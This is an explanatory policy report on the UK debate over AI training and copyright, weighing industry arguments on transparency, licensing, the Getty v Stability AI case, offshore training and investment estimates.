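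They were partly talking about different tasks. A crawler can record the address of every page it downloads, so a developer that keeps those records could search them for a publisher's domain. Identifying every copyright work on those pages, and its owner, is much harder. One page may contain an article, an agency photograph and a quoted poem, each with a different owner. The UK government thought summaries were likely to be more feasible and that disclosing every copyright work might not be feasible at all. Colville's argument is therefore much stronger for disclosing web addresses than for listing every work.

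Some respondents to the consultation proposed a compromise in which developers would publish a general list of datasets, and a copyright owner who suspected a particular breach could ask for details about individual works. This would keep most of the sensitive information private and make data poisoning harder, but a start-up would still have to maintain searchable records.

Sinclair doubted that disclosure would achieve much in any case. He argued that if there were an exception, developers would be listing copying that was legal. But his own design included an opt-out, so copying a work that its owner had reserved would still be illegal, and the owner would need some way to discover it. He also argued that without an exception nobody would train in Britain, so there would be nothing to disclose, but fine-tuning already takes place here.

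The CCIA replied that a developer who ignored a simple opt-out would be unlikely to obey a complicated disclosure rule. That may be true of developers who break the rules deliberately, but it is less convincing for a company that bought a dataset from somebody else and never checked where it came from. The CCIA also argued that a model's outputs provide the evidence for any claim that those outputs infringe copyright. But under current UK law, the copying done during training can itself infringe, even if the model never reproduces the work.

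Walker made a more practical case against source-level disclosure. He cited a Press Gazette list of 36 significant licensing deals, most of them in the United States, where he said there were no transparency requirements. He questioned whether a detailed list of works was necessary if companies could agree prices without one. His argument works reasonably well for a large news group that knows what it owns and can negotiate before handing over its archive. But licensing without disclosure doesn't help an individual author find out what a developer has already copied, and Walker acknowledged that smaller rights holders might not be able to make such deals.

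He did not claim to speak for a united industry, and he took the split among techUK's members over transparency to mean that the subject was still open for discussion. Companies that both own content and build AI tools have reasons to want disclosure from others and to fear having to disclose information themselves. The journal publisher RELX told the government that a public list of the content in an AI system would help rights holders and would also help the system's users judge the quality of the underlying material.

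## Why does the industry say AI training should not need a licence?

The industry's case starts by comparing AI models to human readers. People learn from books and websites without paying for the right to learn, and Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA thinks machines should be able to do the same. He also says nobody could license the whole web. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition agrees that machines should be able to learn this way, but she worries more about money because she thinks a licensing market shuts out small companies.

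*Permission to Learn*, by Matthew Lesh for the centre-right British think tank Onward, is the longest think-tank version of this case. Lesh, who also writes a column for City AM, wrote it before the High Court ruled on Getty's claim against Stability AI. At the time, he feared that a ruling against models from abroad could leave British users without ChatGPT and Gemini. Stability has since won on that point, subject to Getty's appeal, but most of Lesh's argument doesn't depend on the case.

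### Is training a kind of learning?

The industry argues that a model extracting patterns from billions of texts and using them to write something new is doing much the same as a person who learns from a book. A person may earn a living from the facts and ideas she learns from a book, and the author has no claim on her earnings, because copyright protects only how the author expressed them. On this argument, the owner of a work should have a claim only if the model's output is too close to that work.

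Sinclair told the Communications and Digital Committee that copyright was never "intended to police" learning. Ali described training as "the permission to learn on a machine-level scale". Meta said in written evidence that training extracts "non-expressive data and grammatical patterns" and that no single work has a material influence on the model.

Nobody disputes that copyright leaves facts free for anyone to use. A journalist can read a rival's story about a factory closure and write her own, as long as she doesn't copy the rival's paragraphs. The UK government makes the same distinction between facts and wording in its March report, and describes AI models as learning from the information in creative works. But it adds that the models could not learn without human creativity, and that their outputs may compete with the people whose work they learned from.

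The comparison to a human reader has a weakness, because somebody who reads a library book doesn't copy it. Viscount Colville, a peer who works in television, asked Sinclair whether developers make copies to build their datasets. Hayleigh Bosher, the Brunel scholar, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that "it does not matter so much how a copy is made", because the law covers temporary and indirect copies too. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar at Sussex, saw why the comparison appeals intuitively but called it a metaphor "never designed to bear legal weight". He thought that copying works into a training set can infringe copyright.

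Sinclair accepted that developers make copies, but he called the copying "non-expressive" and said developers generally don't share the copies publicly. He said this was why Japan and the EU had created text and data mining (TDM) exceptions, and why the United States had reached a similar position through fair use.

Anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that copyright has nothing to do with training. They can still make the narrower argument that the law should allow copying that nobody reads, because it does authors no harm. Onward defends a similar position. Lesh points out that if every technical copy counted as a reproduction, the law would cover even information that sits in a computer chip for a nanosecond. He wants courts to ask whether the copying undermines creators. His point about fleeting copies is fair, but it does little to justify a dataset that a company keeps and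 reuses.

Models also differ from readers in scale. The US Copyright Office, quoted by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said the comparison "rests on a faulty premise". It said people keep only an imperfect impression of what they read, whereas developers make perfect copies and build models that can produce competing works at "superhuman speed and scale". Lesh answers that copyright has never limited how many books someone may lawfully learn from, and a PhD student may read thousands. He adds that the more varied the reading, the less likely the result is to resemble any one source.

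That is a good answer to the charge of copying, but it doesn't address competition. A well-read student writes one thesis, while a model that has learned from the same books can write for millions of customers at once. A rule that did authors little harm when only people learned from their books could do much more now that machines do too.

### Should courts look only at what comes out?

Lesh and Sinclair both want copyright claims to concern outputs. Lesh quotes the film director James Cameron, who said "You can't control my input" and wanted people to judge his scripts on whether they were too close to somebody else's. A practical advantage is that anyone can compare an output with the original without knowing what the developer used for training.

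An output test would catch a model that has memorised its training material, so the copyright owner would have a claim whichever side's rule applied. Onward's paper says that models do not store or replicate that material verbatim, but Lesh concedes a few pages later that models may produce something very similar to items that appeared often in training. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cites research from 2025 and 2026 on extracting books from open and commercial language models.

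But most of what worries creators would pass the test. Copyright doesn't protect style, so an illustrator usually has no claim against a picture that only looks like her work, even if she loses a commission to it. Lesh denies that AI outputs replace the originals, because anyone who wants to read a particular novel must still get hold of it. That is much less true of stock photographs or advertising jingles, where the customer just needs something suitable. The committee found that AI-generated content was already undercutting paid commissions.

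Lord Knight, another member of the committee, asked Sinclair whether anyone could trace an output to its sources so that their owners could be paid. Sinclair replied that this shouldn't matter, because the output either copies a work or it doesn't. His position is consistent, but it means an owner would earn nothing from a work's contribution to the model as a whole. Knight told the Communications and Digital Committee that the case for paying creators only at the output stage "collapses under scrutiny".

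Another difficulty is that some AI products retrieve material as well as generating it. Roxanne Carter, who works on intellectual property policy at Google, said in evidence that the company's systems were meant to "produce wholly new content" and were not a means of retrieving information. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee pointed out that several Google products, including the AI Overviews in its search results, fetch material from particular websites and summarise it. Such a product can find and summarise a news story published that morning, which goes beyond using what the model learned in training.

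### Haven't readers usually paid?

Knight also objected that AI companies learn from books, television and newspapers without paying for them. When he reads a book, he said, somebody has bought it. The licence fee or advertising pays for the television he watches, and he pays for his newspaper.

Sinclair pointed to the lawful access limit, which means that either the owner made no charge or the developer has paid it. He also doubted that rights holders would be satisfied if a company paid the paywall charge once.

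He was probably right, and this limits Knight's comparison. A developer that buys a £10 novel has paid what any reader pays, and the author has earned a royalty on one copy. Anyone who thinks the developer owes more needs a different reason, such as the scale of the use or the competition it creates.

Sinclair's answer works less well for free websites. A local newspaper without a paywall lets people read its stories at "no charge" but earns money when they see the adverts, whereas a crawler doesn't buy anything from the advertisers. Knight had mentioned advertising, but Sinclair did not address it.

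Colville pointed out that a developer can sell the finished model, which raises the question of why learning that leads to a product should be free. Sinclair told the Communications and Digital Committee that people also sell work based on what they have learned, and that the distinction between commercial and non-commercial work is often unclear. That is a fair criticism of the distinction, but the law already makes it in section 29A, so Sinclair is in effect asking Parliament to change the law.

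### Could anyone license the web?

Someone who rejects the learning argument might still accept an exception on practical grounds. Copyright arises automatically, without registration, so there is no list of protected works and their owners. Developers train the largest language models on billions of web pages or more. A developer who needed permission for each page would have to find its owner and agree terms, even though a single page has almost no effect on the model. If getting permission takes far more work than the permission is worth, requiring a licence amounts to banning the training.

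For example, suppose a developer offers a penny each to license a billion pages. The licences would cost £10 million, which a large AI company could afford. But if tracing each page's owner takes £1 of somebody's time, the search would add £1 billion.

Colville said that clearing rights in television was "jolly complicated" too, but that broadcasters had to do it anyway. Sinclair replied that if clearing the rights for one programme is that hard, clearing them for a large language model is impossible. Baroness Keeley, the chair, responded, "We have heard that it is not." She had already told the witnesses that someone on the next panel was using licensed training data, and that the market for it was growing in news, publishing and photography.

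Other evidence partly supports Keeley. The UK government believes that many AI companies that do not build the most capable models already buy licences where they need them or train on their own data. Getty Images offers an image generator that compensates creators. In late 2025, Universal Music Group reached agreements with the AI music company Udio, and Warner Music Group did the same with its rival Suno.

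These cases show that companies can license the training material for a music or image model, where a few large catalogues hold much of the useful material, but not that anyone could license the open web. Onward gives the example of an old blog whose owner may have forgotten about it, changed email address or died. Under a licensing rule, developers would leave the blog out even though nobody had objected to its use. Lesh also worries that developers limited to out-of-copyright or openly licensed works would train on material that overrepresents white, Western and male points of view.

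However, developers might not have to approach owners one by one. Britain has well-established collective licensing bodies for music, literature, art and film, and they often sell a blanket licence that covers all their members. That removes most of the £1 searches from the example above. A blanket licence won't help with the blog, because no such body represents its owner. Some creators are also wary of blanket deals. The Council of Music Makers told the government that consent to AI use must be "explicit, specific and meaningful", which rules out relying on vague wording in old contracts.

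Automated payment could reach more websites because no person has to negotiate. The UK government describes a Cloudflare system that lets a website set a flat price and charges a crawler when it arrives. Lesh acknowledges this in a footnote but says it would not work for sites that never sign up or whose ownership is unclear.

#### Is a web page worth nothing?

Sinclair told the Communications and Digital Committee that the value of any one piece of content in a web-scale dataset is "in effect, zero". Keeley said other witnesses disagreed. Google put the point more carefully in its written evidence, saying that no particular work is necessary and that models depend on the "total collection of works".

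Google's wording shows what Sinclair's leaves out, which is that there would be no model without the pages, even though removing one at random would hardly change it. The low value of each page is a good reason not to spend much on tracing its owner, but it doesn't prove that the owners as a group deserve nothing. A blanket licence is one way of paying them as a group.

Price also depends on whether a developer can get the material free. The discussion site Reddit once let crawlers collect its pages, but it then began to require permission and has since made major licensing deals with OpenAI and Google. People could still read most posts free after the change. Reddit could charge developers because it controlled access to a very large number of posts, which would have fetched almost nothing individually. The owner of a small website has no such bargaining power, and the UK government expects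 generic pictures and text to fetch little while free alternatives exist.

### Does licensing favour the big companies?

Ali argues that if British law requires a licence, and start-ups can neither match the prices large developers pay nor get an answer from smaller rights holders, only the companies that can pay will get the data.

The UK government accepts much of this. It finds that most reported deals are between large companies, and that a duty to license everything would burden domestic start-ups most. Of the AI companies it has identified in Britain, 70% are micro-businesses. It also notes that large developers may own a social media platform, or have an agreement with one, that lets them train on users' posts.

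Ali's case is stronger than it first looks, because an exception could help start-ups compete with Google and OpenAI even though it would make the same works free for those companies too. The giants already train in countries with looser rules. According to the government, a broad British exception would mainly affect developers in the UK, especially small ones that find it hard to move their training abroad.

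The smaller rights holders' silence is harder to interpret. Ali thinks they are holding out for a bigger buyer. Antony Walker of techUK told the same Communications and Digital Committee hearing about a recent conversation with organisations representing individual creators. He said some of those creators had more or less given up because they believed they no longer had any say in how AI companies used their work. Others may be too busy to reply.

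The right remedy depends on which of these is true. If owners are holding out, an exception would remove their reason to, at least for works that are already online. If they don't know how to license or have lost faith in it, a collective body with a standard contract and a published price might get start-ups what they need without changing copyright law. Colville said small and medium-sized content owners had also complained that the present deals don't work for them, so there may be willing sellers the start-ups haven't found.

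### What developers have been buying

The deals already signed are a partial test of these arguments. By December 2025, CREATe, the copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, had recorded 120 known agreements between rights holders and AI developers around the world. Walker's Press Gazette list of 36 covered a single year. The UK government counted about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the content provider had a British parent company, although it included those of the Financial Times, which has its head office in London but a Japanese owner.

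These counts cover different places and periods, so they do not show a growth rate. All 14 British deals were with four American AI companies, and the government treats the payments as money coming into the UK. Ali and Walker both linked the concentration of deals in the United States to its more permissive law. But British owners have sold to American developers even though Britain has no commercial exception.

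Few licensing agreements disclose their terms, and it is often unclear whether freelance creators get a share. One exception is HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft, which reportedly pays authors $2,500 per book. Hundreds of authors accepted it. The sums are small beside the industry's other costs. The UK government puts worldwide sales of AI training datasets at about £2.2 billion, roughly 1% of global investment in AI in 2024. Because developers take so much text without paying, that figure is a poor guide to what full licensing would cost.

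Most buyers seem to want something they can't get from the open web. Carter told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Google saw a market for archives and specialised datasets but did not think it should license freely available pages. Many deals supply high-quality material for fine-tuning or retrieval-augmented generation. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said developers used to care mainly about the quantity of data but now care about its quality. CREATe says some developers also buy licences to reduce legal risk or because a direct supply is more convenient.

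This pattern supports Sinclair's description of the market, in which companies pay for distinctive datasets and not for the right to learn from a public page. It fits less well with techUK's claim that an exception would lead to more licensing in Britain. The committee was not persuaded, because developers mostly buy paywalled and archived content, which a broad exception would not cover anyway. OpenAI expected such agreements to "continue to come naturally" as more people use AI.

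Whether developers will ever pay for ordinary web pages is less certain. In its March 2026 assessment, the UK government described two possible outcomes under current law. If training on public pages remained lawful or tolerated abroad, and owners couldn't block crawlers effectively, payment for those pages would stay limited. If foreign courts sided with rights holders or blocking improved, the licensing market would spread to those pages. Ministers expected licensing to keep growing in either case, and by May they had not committed to legislate on it.

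Onward is more pessimistic about what a licensing rule would bring creators. Lesh argues that AI companies compete so hard, offering free versions of ChatGPT and Claude and free models to download, that they have little or no revenue to share for public web content. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because the same companies pay for chips, electricity and researchers, which they can't build a model without. They need text too, but they can copy it in another country without buying a British licence.

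## Would UK copyright law push AI investment abroad?

The industry's main warning is that developers will train AI in countries where the law lets them copy works. techUK made this argument most fully on 11 March 2026, in its response to the Lords committee's report. It argued that because training uses a great deal of computing power, data centres, jobs and investment go to the countries where it takes place, and Britain becomes "primarily a deployment market" that uses other countries' models.

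The warning combines three claims, and some are much better supported than others. The first is that training already happens abroad, which is true of the largest models. The second is that copyright is a main cause, which is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from those of electricity costs and the supply of computing power. The third is that a new copyright exception would bring the training to Britain. Little evidence supports this for the largest models, though the case is better for small ones.

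### techUK's argument

techUK said that restricting training in Britain would not stop anyone from training on "globally available data". It would only mean that the jobs and investment arose somewhere else. Antony Walker thought the most likely result of the committee's recommendations was that developers would go on training mainly in the United States, and that American courts would decide the legal framework. He accused the committee of believing that British copyright law could exist "in splendid isolation".

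A reasonable objection to the rights holders' position is that if American companies will copy British novels in Virginia anyway, a UK licensing rule may drive some AI training out of the UK without earning novelists anything.

techUK was less convincing about what the committee's recommendations would change. It said they would "significantly restrict" training and fine-tuning in the UK. But the committee had asked ministers to rule out a new exception, which would leave the existing restriction where it was. The main new burden on developers would have been the transparency duty.

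techUK also said that the government was putting "current and future data infrastructure investment" at risk. The companies behind the current investment committed their money under the present law. Some of them may have been counting on reform, since a Conservative and a Labour government had each proposed an exception. techUK reported warnings from its members but named no company or project that was in doubt.

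TechUK made a better point about "sovereign" AI, meaning models that a country builds and controls itself. The committee wanted Britain to prioritise these models, and techUK replied that their developers would struggle to get enough data. The developers could license works, as the committee would presumably want, but they would then pay for material that their American rivals copy for free.

### An English company that trained abroad

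Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, an English company, is the closest thing to a test of whether a British company can avoid UK copyright law by training elsewhere. The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) says Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, grew out of academic research in Munich and Heidelberg. Stability gave two of the researchers remote access to a cluster of Amazon's servers. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says the servers for the early versions were outside the UK, and Shoosmiths' *Getty drops primary copyright claim against Stability AI* says most of the training reportedly took place in the United States.

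Getty accused Stability of scraping millions of its photographs to train the model. In 2023, Stability asked the court to throw out the training claim, arguing that nothing relevant had happened in Britain. The judge refused, partly because some of Stability's employees and contractors were in the UK or worked for its UK company. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that she saw "strong support" for Stability's position but also found gaps and inconsistencies in the evidence.

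The case went to trial in June 2025, and Getty eventually dropped the training claim for lack of evidence. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Getty called this a "pragmatic decision" and complained that no Stability witness could give clear evidence about how the company had trained the model. Getty also dropped its claim about the pictures that Stable Diffusion produced, because Stability had blocked the relevant prompts, and its database rights claim, which depended on the other two.

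Getty's remaining argument was about imports. Under the 1988 Act, an article from abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty told the High Court that training Stable Diffusion would have been unlawful in the UK, and that this made the model an infringing copy when Stability supplied it there. Getty did not claim that the model contained its photographs.

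The judge accepted that an "article" could be intangible, as University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) notes, but she ruled that this model was not an infringing copy. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, quotes her reasoning that the model's weights stored none of Getty's works and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

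So, for now, a developer can train a model like this one abroad and offer it to British users without the training infringing UK copyright. This supports the first step of techUK's argument. The location of Amazon's servers later helped Stability in court, but that doesn't show Stability chose them to avoid British law.

#### What the appeal could change

In December 2025, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim, calling it a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). In March 2026, DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* predicted a wait of many months. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing late in 2026. The appeal can't decide whether training in Britain infringes copyright, because Getty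 abandoned that claim.

If Getty wins, training abroad will no longer be a legally safe way to supply the British market, at least for companies that let people in Britain download their models. A company that keeps its model on a foreign server and sends users only the answers might argue that it has not imported the model.

A win for Getty would also give developers less reason to move their training out of Britain, since the move would no longer protect them, but more reason to keep their products off the British market. The UK government sees the same danger in option 1, which would apply British copyright rules to models from abroad. It notes that Meta cancelled the European release of one of its Llama models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. But it also says that the EU's transparency requirements have not driven the leading models out of Europe.

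### Did Vinous Ali describe the case correctly?

In December 2025, Ali, of the Startup Coalition, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the Getty case "fell" partly because Stability had been "able to demonstrate" that none of its training took place in the UK. She added that the training had happened in the United States "in a lawful way".

Ali was right about the most important fact, since both sides had by then accepted that the training took place outside the UK. But "demonstrate" overstates what Stability did. Getty could not prove its claim and withdrew it, so the court never had to decide the point. A week after Ali spoke, the High Court ordered that its formal dismissal record that Getty had pursued the training claims until closing submissions and then abandoned them. The judge wanted to prevent anyone, in Britain or elsewhere, from later suggesting that the court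 had ruled on them.

No court had found the American training lawful either. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* says the British judgment came before any decision in Getty's parallel case in California. Ali seemed to know this, because she added that the litigation there was not over.

The judge did find that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks in some respects, because the model could produce pictures with Getty's watermark. She refused Stability permission to appeal against those findings.

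Ali could have drawn a different lesson from the case, one that suits her members better. Stability won on copyright, but only after more than two years of litigation and a trial. The judge said the training claims had been taken as far as closing submissions "at vast expense". A start-up in Manchester can rent the same American servers as Stability, but if its engineers work in Manchester, a rights holder can ask whether any of them downloaded part of the dataset there, and a British court may let that question go to trial. A large American developer with its engineers and servers in California faces much less of this risk.

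### Do jobs go where the servers are?

techUK then argues that investment and jobs go where models are trained. The UK government says it knows of no frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) being trained in UK data centres, but it knows of British companies and employees who help develop them. Engineers in London can design a model, write its code and test it while the copying and computation for training happen in another country.

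The government cites Google DeepMind as its example of a British-based company that has produced frontier models while training them abroad. It estimates that frontier development added about £2 billion to the UK economy in 2024. So a good deal of skilled work has stayed in Britain even though the servers are elsewhere. The separation between work and servers is even clearer in the Stability case, which involved an English company, researchers from a German university and Amazon's servers outside the UK.

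Demand for computing power is more closely tied to where training happens. techUK argues that training creates "sustained demand" for computing and data infrastructure, so Britain will build less of it if training happens overseas. That seems right for the very large clusters that frontier training needs. But companies also need data centres to run finished models for customers, which they can do in Britain without copying the training data. Under the High Court's ruling, a model that stores no protected works is not an infringing copy, so hosting one in Britain should be fairly safe unless the appeal succeeds. A "deployment market" would still need data centres, though perhaps fewer and of a different kind.

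### Is copyright the main reason?

The UK's share of the world's "notable" AI models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to around 3% in 2020–24 and 0% in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures used by the government. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a database of these models. The government thinks copyright is probably a barrier for British companies that want to train frontier models, but says the supply of computing power and the cost of energy may also explain the decline.

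It is hard to blame a change in the law for the fall in Britain's share. The share was highest before 2014, when Britain had no exception for text and data mining (TDM) and its copyright rules were slightly stricter than they are now. Developers have since begun to train on billions of web pages, which makes existing copyright rules matter much more, but they also need far more chips and electricity. Copyright and computing costs became bigger obstacles at about the same time, and the fall alone is not enough to tell which of them caused it.

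The 0% figure should also be read with caution because it covers a single year and, as a share, can fall when other countries produce more. It is also hard to reconcile with the government's description of Google DeepMind as a British-based firm that has produced frontier models. Epoch presumably counts those models as American, in which case part of the decline reflects who owns the companies.

In the same assessment, the government says that present law "effectively prohibits" training in the UK of foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many purposes. This doesn't prove that copyright is the main reason developers train models abroad, because they might do so anyway. If electricity in Britain is too expensive for a frontier training run, for example, the developer will go elsewhere whatever the copyright rules are.

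#### Walker's ranking and Ali's ceiling

Baroness Keeley asked the industry witnesses how much copyright matters compared with computing power, energy, capital and skills. Walker told the Communications and Digital Committee that it was "of pretty equal relevance". He feared it would become more important if Britain made its rules less permissive, because companies would have a greater incentive to train models overseas.

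This is more modest than techUK's written warnings. If copyright is one of five roughly equal factors, Parliament could fix it and most of the problem would remain. Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA replied that the factors can't be treated separately, since a bad copyright regime could undo the government's work on energy and skills. He also cited an estimate of the investment at stake from a study the CCIA had commissioned.

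Ali called copyright "a ceiling to our ambition". She said the money ministers were already spending on AI would not be enough if start-ups couldn't get data. On this view, copyright can be decisive without being the largest obstacle, because a company needs chips, power, staff, money and data, and the lack of any one of them can stop it.

That is a fair way to think about it, but it applies equally to the other four limits. Removing one limit helps only until a company reaches the next. A start-up that is allowed to copy the whole web but can't afford the electricity to train on it is no better off.

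Walker told the same Communications and Digital Committee hearing that energy costs are less prohibitive for small models and for refinements to existing ones, which can be just as valuable. If he is right, copyright is a relatively larger obstacle for a company that fine-tunes a model on legal textbooks than for one that wants to build a rival to ChatGPT. The industry's argument is therefore stronger for fine-tuning than for building large models, although its warnings are usually about the latter.

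#### The university spin-out

Ali's best example of the limit was a university team that has trained a model on journal articles under section 29A and wants to start a company. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that the researchers are then "prevented" from commercialising their work, because the exception covers only non-commercial use.

She was right about the dataset, because the new company could not keep using the copied articles to improve its product unless it bought licences or found another exception. But she may have been wrong about the model. If the High Court is correct that a model storing no copies is not an infringing copy, the company might be able to sell the model the university had already trained, as long as the research really was non-commercial at the time. No court has decided this, and an investor may not want to fund the test case.

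Even so, the difficulty is real, because AI products need regular updating and a company that can sell one version but can't lawfully train the next has a poor business. Ali did not name a spin-out that had met this problem, and the UK government doesn't say how many have. It does note that Epoch's records include many models from British universities, healthcare organisations and scientific research companies. Only the organisations that copy protected works in the UK would gain from an exception, and it isn't known how many do.

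### The AI sector's growth under the present law

The UK's AI sector added about £12 billion to the economy in 2024, more than double the 2023 figure. According to the UK government, the sector had just under 6,000 companies and about 86,000 employees that year. Companies headquartered outside the UK earned 52% of its revenue. So foreign AI companies were doing a lot of business in Britain under the current copyright law, and Britain was also the world's third-largest destination for AI investment.

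This is good evidence against the strongest version of the warning, that copyright will drive AI companies out of the country altogether, but weaker evidence against techUK's actual claim. AI boomed in much of the world during those years, and the UK sector might have grown even faster under a looser rule. Most of the output also came from outside frontier development. A company can sell AI software to British banks for years without training a large model in the UK, which is roughly what techUK means by a deployment market.

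#### Start-ups that think about leaving

A survey by Tech Nation, an organisation that supports British technology start-ups, seems to give the industry's case only limited support. About one in three UK AI start-ups were considering relocating, but mostly for commercial reasons. The UK government reports that over 25% cited better funding or access to a larger market, while just over 10% cited the regulatory environment.

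The government attributes the reasons to "these firms", which suggests that the percentages cover only the third of start-ups that were considering a move. In that case, only about 3% or 4% of all AI start-ups were both considering leaving and citing regulation. If the percentages cover every start-up in the survey, the figure is just over 10%. Regulation includes data protection, employment law and much else, so the share with copyright in mind is smaller unless every firm that cited regulation meant copyright.

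The survey also measures plans to leave the UK, which is slightly different from what techUK fears. A start-up that wants to avoid British copyright law can keep its office in London and train on servers abroad, as Stability did, and the survey would not count it as planning to leave. The low figure for regulation is therefore stronger evidence against many companies leaving than against training moving abroad.

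Another survey in the UK government's assessment was also not specific to copyright. ACT, a trade body for small technology companies, found that nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays, and that more than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulations. The government could not tell whether copyright had contributed to these problems.

### Does copyright stop businesses using AI?

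Ministers care about AI adoption as well as training because they expect most of the productivity gains to come from businesses that use AI. Around 1% of UK businesses told the Office for National Statistics that copyright risk was preventing or delaying their use of AI. The UK government explains in a footnote that about 3% of all businesses said regulation was a barrier, and 37% of those named copyright risk as one of the regulatory barriers.

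Regulation plays a larger role in other surveys. In research for the technology department, 28% of businesses said regulation was preventing them from adopting AI, though this again included data protection. The main barriers were seeing no need for AI and lacking the skills to use it. In another survey, more businesses said regulation helps them adopt new technology (28%) than called it a barrier (19%). The answers differ so much that the wording of the question and the choice of respondents probably matter a great deal.

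The 1% is still the most direct figure on copyright, and it suggests that few businesses see copyright as an obstacle. That makes sense, because most of them don't train AI models. Among businesses that use AI, about 44% use ready-made external software, while about 22% use AI they developed themselves.

But the survey doesn't count products that nobody built. If a start-up drops its plan for a British AI legal assistant because the textbook licences cost too much, the solicitors who might have bought it won't report copyright as a barrier. The 1% may also include some of the companies with the most to gain. Research for Microsoft by Public First, a policy consultancy, found that 39% of businesses already doing text and data mining saw legal risks as a barrier to using more AI, though the UK government could not say how much of this was due to copyright.

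### Would a new exception bring training to Britain?

The UK government assessed how each of its options would affect developers but put no monetary value on any of them. The table gives its conclusions on the three options most relevant to this argument.

| Option | Frontier training in the UK | Fine-tuning and smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | Copyright remains a significant constraint | Copyright may hold them back; more evidence needed |
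| 2: broad exception | Possible in theory, if other barriers such as energy costs also fall | May grow, with small firms likely to gain most |
| 3: exception with opt-out | There may still be none | Uncertain; depends on how many owners opt out |

Option 2 was the most helpful to developers, though mainly to the small British firms that can't easily train abroad.

TechUK had defended option 3 as a compromise that would get more training done in Britain, but it might not reverse the loss that techUK warned about. The government thought option 3 would make the UK more attractive than it is today but less competitive than it would be under option 2. The transparency rules and the cost of licensing opted-out works might still deter frontier developers. In the worst case, small companies would find the rules too expensive to follow and get too little data in return, while large ones carried on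 training abroad.

Some outside evidence links looser copyright to more investment. The UK government cites 2017 research by Palmedo, which associated fair use with 5.25% higher research spending by technology and hardware companies. But countries with fair use differ from the rest in many other ways, and the research predates today's large models. It can't show that a UK copyright exception would persuade anyone to build a training cluster in Britain rather than somewhere with cheaper electricity, such as Texas.

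The benefit of an exception also depends on the law in other countries. At present, developers that want to copy without a licence can train in the United States, so a British exception would offer them little new. A broad exception would probably attract the most training to Britain if American courts decided that such training infringes copyright, because some developers might then move their training here. British rights holders, such as authors and musicians, would also have the most to lose in that case, because the UK government expects that developers would otherwise start buying more licences.

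## How strong are the industry's investment figures?

Much of the industry's economic case rests on two estimates, one funded by the CCIA and the other by Microsoft. Matthew Sinclair's claim that a text and data mining (TDM) exception is worth 20% to 40% of UK AI investment comes from the CCIA estimate, which depends heavily on a poll of people who work in AI. The consultancy Public First estimated for Microsoft that AI could add up to £510 billion to Britain's annual GDP by 2035, but more than half of that gain would come regardless of what happened to copyright.

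### Where the CCIA's 20% to 40% comes from

When Sinclair gave the figure to the Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025, Baroness Keeley asked him three times, "20% to 40% of what?" He replied that he meant UK AI investment, and that the share came to about £1 billion to £2 billion a year, equivalent to 2% to 4% of all business research and development (R&D). Both ends of the range imply that Britain would attract about £5 billion of AI investment a year if it had an exception, since £1 billion is 20% of that and £2 billion is 40%.

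His source was Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), which the CCIA commissioned. The consultancy compared UK investment in a single year, 2025, with and without an exception. Its baseline was $6.4 billion, or £4.8 billion at the exchange rate it used.

Europe Economics began with worldwide AI investment. It took $93.5 billion for 2021 from Stanford University's AI Index and a projection of $320 billion for 2025 from the Financial Times, which together imply growth of 36% a year and about $235 billion in 2024. It did not show that the two sources count the same kinds of spending, and definitions vary widely. An OECD table in the same study puts venture capital investment in AI at only $123 billion in 2024. But the $235 billion estimate is fairly close to the £197 billion (about $260 billion) that the UK government uses for that year.

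The consultancy then assumed that Britain gets 2% of the world total and that 67.5% of AI investment is "TDM-sensitive", meaning it relies on publicly available data that may be under copyright. Britain would keep its 2% share of a growing market if it had an exception. Without one, its TDM-sensitive investment would either stay at the 2024 level or fall 40% below it, while the rest of its AI investment grew as normal. The table shows the calculation; the 2024 total and the last figure in the bottom row follow from the study's other numbers.

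| | 2024 | 2025 with an exception | 2025 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment | $235bn | $320bn | $320bn |
| TDM-sensitive part (67.5%) | $159bn | $216bn | $216bn |
| UK's TDM-sensitive investment | $3.2bn | $4.3bn | $1.9bn–$3.2bn |
| All UK AI investment | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | $4.0bn–$5.3bn |

The gap is $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion (£0.8 billion to £1.8 billion), or 17% to 38% of $6.4 billion. Sinclair rounded these percentages to 20% and 40%. Europe Economics reached £1 billion to £2 billion only by adding about $270 million for scientific research, legal and financial analysis, and pharmaceuticals, so Sinclair was slightly wrong to describe the whole amount as AI investment.

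The 17% at the low end comes from assuming that Britain would get none of the year's growth in TDM-sensitive investment, not from measuring how investors respond to copyright. Britain would lose that money only relative to a forecast, since its total AI investment would still rise from $4.7 billion to $5.3 billion. Investment falls only in the worse scenario.

Europe Economics gave several reasons to expect that worse scenario. Some companies may have invested in Britain because they expected an exception, and a formal refusal could make them leave. Rights holders might sue more often. AI investment might also concentrate in a few favourable countries as the industry matures. These are sensible reasons to expect some harm, but they don't establish whether it would be 4% or 40%. The consultancy also left out any investment Britain had already lost, so its estimate could be too low.

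The 40% fall is a poor guide to the effect of the March 2026 decision, because ministers did not formally refuse an exception. It also doesn't help in choosing between options 2 and 3. Europe Economics assumed that Parliament could design an "effective" exception and took no view on opt-outs, the industry bodies' main point of disagreement.

### One poll, several publications

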